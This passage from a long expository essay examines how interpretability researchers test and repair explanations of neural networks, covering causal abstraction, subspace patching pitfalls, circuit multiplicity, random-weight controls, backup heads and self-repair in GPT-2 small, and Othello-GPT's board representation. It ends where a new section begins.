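A researcher who has run out of candidate backup heads can still switch to another kind of ablation, or decide that the information sits in a more complicated pattern of activations than she assumed. Some interpretability methods can fit an explanation well even to a network that has learned nothing. Such a fit is poor evidence by Mayo's criterion, because the explanation would probably have passed the test even if it were false.

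### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use a framework called causal abstraction to test claims that a network runs a particular algorithm. If such a claim is true, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network should alter the output in the same way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply this to sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it more than any other in language models. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second. The algorithm then answers with the other name. The test goes as follows:

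1. Run the network on a base sentence, in which the second-named person gives, and on a source sentence, in which the first-named person does. Record the activations at one layer for both.
2. Apply an alignment map, which is a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers. Certain entries in the new list stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those entries from the source's list into the base's list, reverse the map, and let the network finish.
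4. Make the same change in the algorithm and compare the answers. The algorithm now takes Juana to be the giver, so it answers "Kristi".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually read a score near 100% as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

But nobody knows the right alignment map beforehand. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the network's answers after the swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. What a high score means therefore depends on how flexible the map is. Most researchers allow only rotations, following the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions.

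Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The most important condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Every possible output must also be reachable from some activation in each layer, and the network needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The remaining condition, which language models meet, is a technical one about the set of inputs. Roughly, the activations then still identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore pair each swap with some activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, but the map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

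A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps for four Pythia models, which are open language models built for research, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. When the map was itself a small neural network, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes, and it scored 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It fitted the two smallest models less well after training than before.

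Restricting the map to rotations, which are linear, makes the fit depend partly on what the network has learned. The largest model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every step, including before training, whereas the score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. But a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the match with training favours linear maps.

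One reply is that the restriction matters little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to store such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

Sutter and colleagues report another safeguard in an appendix. In their main experiment, the same names could appear in both the training and test sentences. When they used entirely different names in the test sentences, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained network but still fitted the trained one perfectly. So the claim that "the network encodes this variable non-linearly" need not be a protective patch. Someone who proposes it after a rotation has failed should show that the new map works on cases that weren't used to fit it.

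### Patches that create an effect

Linear methods can mislead too. In subspace patching, a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how such a patch can produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a layer has two directions, u and w, at right angles. Along u the activation is +1 for French text and −1 for English text, but later layers ignore u. Along w the activation is 0 for all ordinary text, but if something raised it to 1, the model would reply in French. Writing the two values as a pair, English text gives (−1, 0) and French text gives (1, 0). A researcher now patches from French into English:

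- Patching along u gives (1, 0), and nothing happens because later layers ignore u.
- Patching along w gives (−1, 0), and nothing happens because both texts have 0 there.
- Patching along the diagonal between u and w gives (0, 1). The French activation lies further along the diagonal than the English one, and the patch makes up the difference by moving the activation diagonally, which raises w as well as u. The model replies in French.

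The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the language of the text along the diagonal. Since w is also 0 for real French text, this mechanism isn't what makes the model reply in French to a French reader. She could have noticed the problem by copying over the whole activation, which gives (1, 0) and changes nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that a patch is not necessarily misleading because it involves a direction that later layers ignore. Earlier layers might write the language along the diagonal, with later layers reading only the w part of it. Patching along the diagonal would then be right, and the change in u would be a harmless by-product. This is a good reason not to reject a patch merely because part of it has no effect. In the example, though, it matters whether w ever changes on ordinary text, which a researcher can measure.

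A patch can pass this check and still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a copy of an ordinary English language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. The model also has a direction that it regularly uses to control whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two directions at 45 degrees yields a "feature" that seems to turn the subject's gender into the verb's number. If a researcher swaps this feature from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the model prefers "are" to "is".

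They then produced the same effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, with no extra neuron. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the activations and then applied a further linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. They call the resulting features parasite features and prove that linear maps can find them whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output.

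That case is harmless because nobody would believe that a competent model picks its verbs by gender. The second case is more worrying because it looks just like a successful repair. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. A plausible explanation is that it keeps track of whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, which was an anomaly for the explanation. With the slightly more flexible map, the swap worked. This result could easily be taken as evidence that the carry variable had been there all along and that rotations were too crude to find it.

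Two checks count against that repair. In the two dimensions the map picked out, the direction separating "carry" from "no carry" was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. When the researchers ran the same analysis on real subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions lined up. They also found that removing both dimensions from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model needed these dimensions to carry, accuracy should have dropped much further. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have made up for the loss, so they call this strong evidence, not proof, that the model doesn't use the feature.

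### What patching one head at a time leaves open

Patching whole components avoids the problem with directions but has its own limitation. Suppose patching a head raises the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.5. Someone describing the circuit would like to say that the head contributes 0.5, and that this figure holds when other heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why experiments on one head at a time generally can't support this claim.

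Let head A feed into head B, and write a and b for their outputs. If the researcher patches A, then B recomputes its output in the normal way, which we can suppose is b = ma + c. If she patches B, A keeps its original value a₀. She never sees what happens when A has changed and B does something other than respond normally. Now add this term to any explanation of how the two heads affect the output:

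(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero when she patches only B, and the second is zero when she patches only A. So the explanations with and without the term make the same predictions for every experiment she has run, but their predictions can differ greatly when both heads change.

Patching heads one at a time leaves more of an explanation undetermined as the number of heads grows. Suppose an explanation can be any polynomial up to degree three. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching determines only 7 combinations of them. With five heads, it has 56 coefficients, and patching determines only 16 combinations, which leaves about 71% of the degrees of freedom undetermined.

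Real networks are less tidy than this, which makes such interactions easier to detect. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models and never found an interaction of this kind that was completely invisible to single patches, though it was very faint. In 171 of the runs, the visible effect of the interaction, measured by its mean square, was more than ten times as large when they patched both places at once.

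They also propose a direct test that measures B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A changed. They tried it on the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the answer to the output and others influence where those heads attend. When they held a copying head's own output fixed, changing one of the influencing heads altered the copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remains unresolved, but the loophole seems to matter little in this circuit. Anyone who attributes a failed prediction to an interaction between two heads can run the same test.

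### Many explanations of one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, determine a single set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one.

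The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and where it computes them.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logical steps that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8. This makes more than 45,000 explanations, all of which pass the usual test perfectly. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention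 accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

These totals include near-duplicates, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But they also include explanations that describe different algorithms, and those explanations can't all be right about what the network does.

The circuit search found a median of 38 explanations in networks with two neurons per layer and 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either.

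Language models are far larger than these networks and learn much more than XOR. Méloux and colleagues grant that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. They also trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Another response is that nobody needs a unique explanation, because an engineer can use any explanation that lets her predict or control a network. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allow prediction and control. I don't expect this defence to help with repairs, however. A researcher who replaces a failed circuit with one of the 84 others has an explanation that works as well as the old one did before the failure, but she has still learned very little about which of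 them the network uses.

### How much depends on the analyst

Even with one method, the result depends on its settings. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. For indirect object identification, they often calculate

faithfulness = 100 × (gap in the ablated model) / (gap in the full model)

where the gap is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong name. The ablated model is the one in which they have knocked out everything outside the circuit.

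In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices involved in measuring a circuit's faithfulness. A researcher must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, what replacement value to use, and at which positions in the text to use it. The researcher must also choose whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to target the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. They found that scores were very sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method, and concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

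In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how much such choices affect the final explanation. He studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven settings, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the metric and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. He preregistered the analysis and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". He wanted to know whether companies could use such statements in the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, where two competent analysts ought to reach compatible conclusions.

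One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. Two of the 7,561 picked at random gave different explanations 73.2% of the time. The most common explanation (41.1%) was that the computation happens in early layers and is widely distributed. The second most common (28.5%) was that a sparse circuit in late layers performs it.

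The headline figure overstates the disagreement about mechanism because much of it concerns circuit size, which the threshold rule largely determines. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search does find something. But if analysts disagree about a quarter of the time on whether the early, middle or late layers matter most, they can still often choose the answer they like. The experiment covers one model and one task, and Mahale has preregistered a replication on a second model.

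Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret such differences more mildly. They gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted across five models looked different for rare and common tokens. This difference could easily be misread as evidence that the models have a special mechanism for rare tokens.

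The researchers tested this by using each circuit on the other kinds of token. Connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers call the false appearance of separate mechanisms phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms. The tests may still have missed very small differences, or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

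They also found that one of Miller's choices had a large effect. Accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points better if the researchers kept all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only those the search had selected. A circuit's measured accuracy can therefore depend on connections that aren't part of its explanation.

Mahale argues that phantom specialization can't account for his own results, because his circuits didn't behave alike. He measured how often two circuits got the same sentences right, and they scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because about a third of his circuits had only ten connections and got roughly half the sentences right, so they hardly explain how the model does the task. The largest circuits gave matching results on 92% of sentences, although they tended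 to make their few mistakes on different ones. The two studies are also compatible, because Bayat Makou's group kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

Researchers can remove some of this instability. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun a circuit search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. They keep the components that the search nearly always includes, discard those it nearly always leaves out, and make no claim about the rest. They can then prove, at a chosen level of confidence, that adding, removing or replacing a few examples would not change their decision to keep or discard a component. In an image classifier's circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept neurons for teeth but not a neuron for birds. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate on unusual images.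 But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so an analyst who changes the metric or ablation may still get a different circuit.

### Controls on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of tiny regions without correcting for those that would appear active by chance.

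*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's decision, could still look plausible after they randomized the classifier's weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs pick out seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. *Dead Salmons* adds a small example of its own, in which 300 film reviews were run through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns of activation correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

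A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations in that example, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights scrambles its input but may preserve the information in it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, with exact arithmetic, an untrained transformer almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. So a classifier can find the tone of a review in those activations even though the network never learned to compute it.

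An obvious control is therefore to run the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If the result is just as good, the input, the architecture and the method are enough to produce it, and it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. The non-linear alignment maps failed this control when training and test sentences shared names, scoring 100% on untrained models, but passed it when the test names were new. Researchers can also randomize just one block of the network to find where a mechanism arose, or use a partly trained copy to find when.

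*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls passing this control a low bar. Training gives a network many kinds of structure that a method can misread. An untrained model probably has no direction that reliably switches verbs from singular to plural, so the false link between gender and verbs could easily pass the control. The control also can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random one.

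A repaired explanation also needs a new control. Suppose an explanation that used a rotation failed on both the trained and the untrained network, and the researcher then found a more flexible map that works on the trained one. The old control tested only the rotation, and the new map might fit the untrained network just as well. She should search for a map on the untrained network too, with the same flexibility and as many attempts as she made on the trained one.

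## Adding a component: backup heads in a language model circuit

The puzzle of the two name-copying heads has a real counterpart in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed three heads that seemed to supply the model's answer and found that the model still answered correctly. They proposed that other heads take over. Several groups have since tested this proposal, and the evidence supports some parts of it much better than others.

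### How the circuit works

The task is indirect object identification, as in the mango example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

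According to their explanation, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
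| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" too, but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

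The evidence for the three name movers looked strong. On average, 59% of their attention went to the right name. Wang and colleagues used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### An ablation that did almost nothing

If the name movers supply the answer, removing them should ruin the model's performance. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the gap shrank by only 5%.

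The ablation itself probably didn't cause this result. The researchers had replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same form but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". This average preserves the grammar but contains almost no information about which name is the answer.

They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the answer, this time in the damaged model. Some heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They kept eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John".

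So far the repair had no independent support. Wang and colleagues had picked the eight heads because those heads compensated on the same kind of sentence that produced the anomaly. They acknowledged that the cause and the mechanism were both unclear.

They did run one demanding test, called completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether performance changed by the same amount. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class. A simpler circuit without the backups and negative heads did worse, so the additions improved the explanation. But when they searched for the most damaging choice of heads, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, so the circuit was still missing something. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this search.

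They also guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach a model to cope with missing heads. If the guess is right, we can predict that models trained without dropout shouldn't compensate.

### The same effect without dropout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers, instead of single heads, in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout.

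"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because losing a layer should also disrupt later ones. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The general term for such compensation is self-repair.

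*The Hydra Effect* reports that, across 1,209 prompts, self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score, and lowered it less once a layer promoting that answer was removed. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from these blocks.

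The result rules out dropout as a general explanation, though dropout may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2 small. It also confirms that compensation occurs in more than one model and one kind of sentence. It isn't evidence about the eight heads, because the model, the task and the size of the ablated parts were different.

### The heads that oppose the answer

The two negative name movers were odd from the start, because they lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong.

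*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed more specifically that the negative heads suppress any word the model is about to repeat. For example, after the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. When that prediction is present, a copy-suppression head attends back to "love" in the phrase and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. On this account, the negative heads do the same in sentences about Mary and John, where the repeated word happens to be the right answer.

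This made predictions about all kinds of text, and McDougall and colleagues tested it on one of the two heads, head 7 in layer 10. They sampled from the 5% of cases in ordinary web text where the head had the largest effect. Among the sampled cases where the head helped the model, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most.

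Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) / (shift with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, meaning that if removing the head's direct effect shifts the predictions by 100 units, leaving only copy suppression shifts them by about 23. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word. Still, the explanation now covers most of what the head does in ordinary text, whereas before it covered only one artificial task.

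Copy suppression also explains part of the original anomaly. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads, and that part doesn't require any head to take over the name movers' function.

The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed. To test whether they respond to the prediction of "Mary" itself, the researchers removed the direction for that prediction from the signal reaching the backup heads. Most of them behaved much as before, and what switches them on remained unexplained.

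### Self-repair in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair then accounts for the other 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in many later-layer heads, across model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

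One cause of self-repair is layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides its list of numbers by a measure of their overall size before producing its output. Removing a head usually reduces this overall size, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the list counts for more. In Pythia-1B, some heads in the last layer showed self-repair even though no other heads or neurons come after them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication.

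Another cause is a small number of neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so the neuron a researcher identifies for one prompt may not be the one responsible on the next.

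Rushing and Nanda also question the word "backup". On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated. They also do so when given the input that the regular name movers normally receive. This suggests that both groups can do the same job, and that the regular name movers usually do it first because they come earlier in the model. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but they came to think that much of the effect may be a by-product of other mechanisms, or of pushing a model into states that never occur in normal use.

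### Conditional co-ablation

None of these studies offered a general way to find the parts that compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues proposed one in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026).

A perfect backup head has no visible effect in the intact model. Suppose the right answer scores 3 whenever either a primary head or its backup is working, and 0 otherwise. Removing only the backup changes nothing, and neither does removing an irrelevant head. Once the primary head is gone, removing the backup lowers the score to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that in such a case the backup and the irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

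Their method therefore removes every candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set S:

growth(u) = E(removing u when S is already gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

Here u is the candidate and E measures how much the model's output changes, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. The subtraction matters because a head that is equally important in both conditions isn't a backup. Candidates whose importance grows the most rank first.

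With the three name movers as the primary set, the ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. A randomly chosen backup therefore outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best of the standard attribution methods tested, which estimate each head's importance from the intact model alone, scored 0.665. Measuring importance only after the removal, without the subtraction, scored 0.758. Two other rankings based on the intact model did much better, with 0.93 for ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers and 0.96 for ranking them by their attention to the right name. So these backups aren't completely hidden before the ablation, although the attention ranking requires knowing what the heads are supposed to do.

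Gong and colleagues then checked whether any equally disruptive ablation would bring out the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With these sets as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40. They also held the normalisation step fixed, which raised the original score to 0.983, so the backups weren't an artefact of rescaling.

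These scores are weaker evidence about the repair than they seem, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by removing the name movers and looking for growth. Gong and colleagues made a second reference list that avoids this circularity by searching the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and would copy it, but contribute little to the answer. They found five, three of which were on the original list. After removing the name movers, they froze these five heads, holding their outputs at the values from the intact model so that they couldn't respond. The gap fell by a further 0.51, compared with 0.13 for matched controls. This is a novel prediction in Worrall's sense, because Gong and colleagues didn't need the result of the ablation to choose the five heads.

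The most direct test is to remove the backups as well:

| Heads removed | Loss in the gap (originally 2.57) |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 |
| All 11 together | 1.30 |
| Sum of the 11 heads' separate effects | 0.67 |

Removing both groups together did about twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was close to the sum. This is strong evidence that the two groups can substitute for each other.

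With the three name movers and eight backups all removed, about half of the gap remains. When only the name movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution to the gap rises by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, so the named backups supply only about half of the compensation that comes from heads. The negative heads are among those 133, which fits what McDougall and colleagues found.

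Outside this circuit, the evidence for the method is weaker. On average, four of its top eight candidates were on the list of documented backups. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads it chose always did more damage than removing random ones, though an older gradient-based method did slightly better on average. When Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after subtraction to that older method, it scored 0.938 on the original backups, so the subtraction seems to matter more than the particular formula.

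### An excuse for any failed ablation

A researcher whose ablation fails can now reasonably cite several papers showing that language models compensate for ablated components. As in the earlier Bayesian calculation, a failed ablation is weaker evidence against her core claim if she had reason to expect backups, and widespread self-repair is a reason to expect them.

But it isn't evidence that compensation happened in her case. Rushing and Nanda's results vary too much between heads and tokens to support that inference, and they note anecdotally that some kinds of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to benefit from self-repair at all. "Something else compensated" could also mean several things. If she means normalisation, she can hold it fixed and repeat the ablation. If she means that suppression has weakened, she should find heads or neurons that were lowering the answer's score before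 the ablation. If she means a substitute, she has to name it and remove it too.

Naming a backup head is now easy, which creates a new risk of naming the wrong one. Conditional co-ablation ranks all the remaining heads for any primary set a researcher supplies, even one unrelated to the task, so some head will always rank first. A high rank is a reason to test a head on new sentences and compare it with other heads from similar layers.

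The controls also need enough repetitions. Freezing the eight documented backups removed 0.57 of the gap. Freezing random sets removed 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a random set could easily have matched the backups. The joint removal is much better evidence than this comparison.

Half of the gap remains after the loss of eleven heads, so someone could keep proposing backups for the backups, and each proposal might pass its test. But every addition weakens the original claim that three heads supply the answer, and if the list keeps growing, the circuit will eventually include most of the model.

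### Which parts became findings

The general claim that later parts of a language model make up for missing ones is a genuine finding. It meets Lakatos's requirement that a theory predict new facts that turn out to be true, since researchers confirmed it in a different task, in a model trained without dropout, and in ordinary text.

The claim about the eight heads is a finding about them as a group. Removing them together with the name movers does far more damage than one would expect from their separate effects, and the heads picked out in the intact model took over as predicted. Exactly which heads belong to the group is much less certain, because membership depends on an arbitrary threshold and two of the five heads on the independent list weren't among the original eight.

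The idea of a dedicated reserve is less well established, since some of these heads move names even when nothing is missing. Dropout turned out not to be a general cause. Copy suppression replaced the guess about hedging and is probably the best result of the episode, because it explains most of what one head does in ordinary text and a large part of the anomaly.

A narrower version of Wang and colleagues' core claim still holds. The three name movers copy the answer in the intact model, but the model doesn't depend on them. None of these studies has identified the signal that makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" when the name movers are removed.

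## Changing what counts as a representation: Othello-GPT and linear features

Wang and colleagues repaired their explanation by adding heads to a circuit. A researcher can also keep the wording of an explanation and change what one of its terms refers to. A researcher can do this to dodge a failed test, as in the redefinition of "copies the name" for the two-head circuit. But the change can also lead to better tests, as it did with a small network trained on the board game Othello.

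### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim at stake was the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In its usual form, an activation a is a sum of scaled directions:

a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction for the first feature and s₁ is how strongly that feature is present. If d₁ stands for French and d₂ for legal language, a French contract has large values of both s₁ and s₂.

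Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version applies to some or many of a network's features, and the strong version to all or nearly all of them. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many features that are directions doesn't show how many aren't. The weak version is also very hard to refute, since finding one feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

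What Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, so a long enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model. He doubts this, partly because a program may need a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, even though the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could contain something similar, and a researcher who looked only at which texts activate it would struggle to say what it means.

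Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis differently, into linear representation (the network stores features as a sum of directions) and linear accessibility (a linear calculation can recover them). A network could have the first without the second. If only k of m features are active at a time, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them, provided the recovery method can be non-linear. So when a linear method fails to find a feature, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the feature is stored linearly but hard to read, or that the researcher looked for the wrong feature.

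### A board that linear probes couldn't read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the sequence of squares played, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because a version trained without games that start with one of the opening moves did almost as well.

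To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. Its error rate was at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained model. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained model its error rate stayed above 25%, so it wasn't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

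The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe decoded a board with one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". This conclusion was an anomaly for the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

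### Mine and theirs

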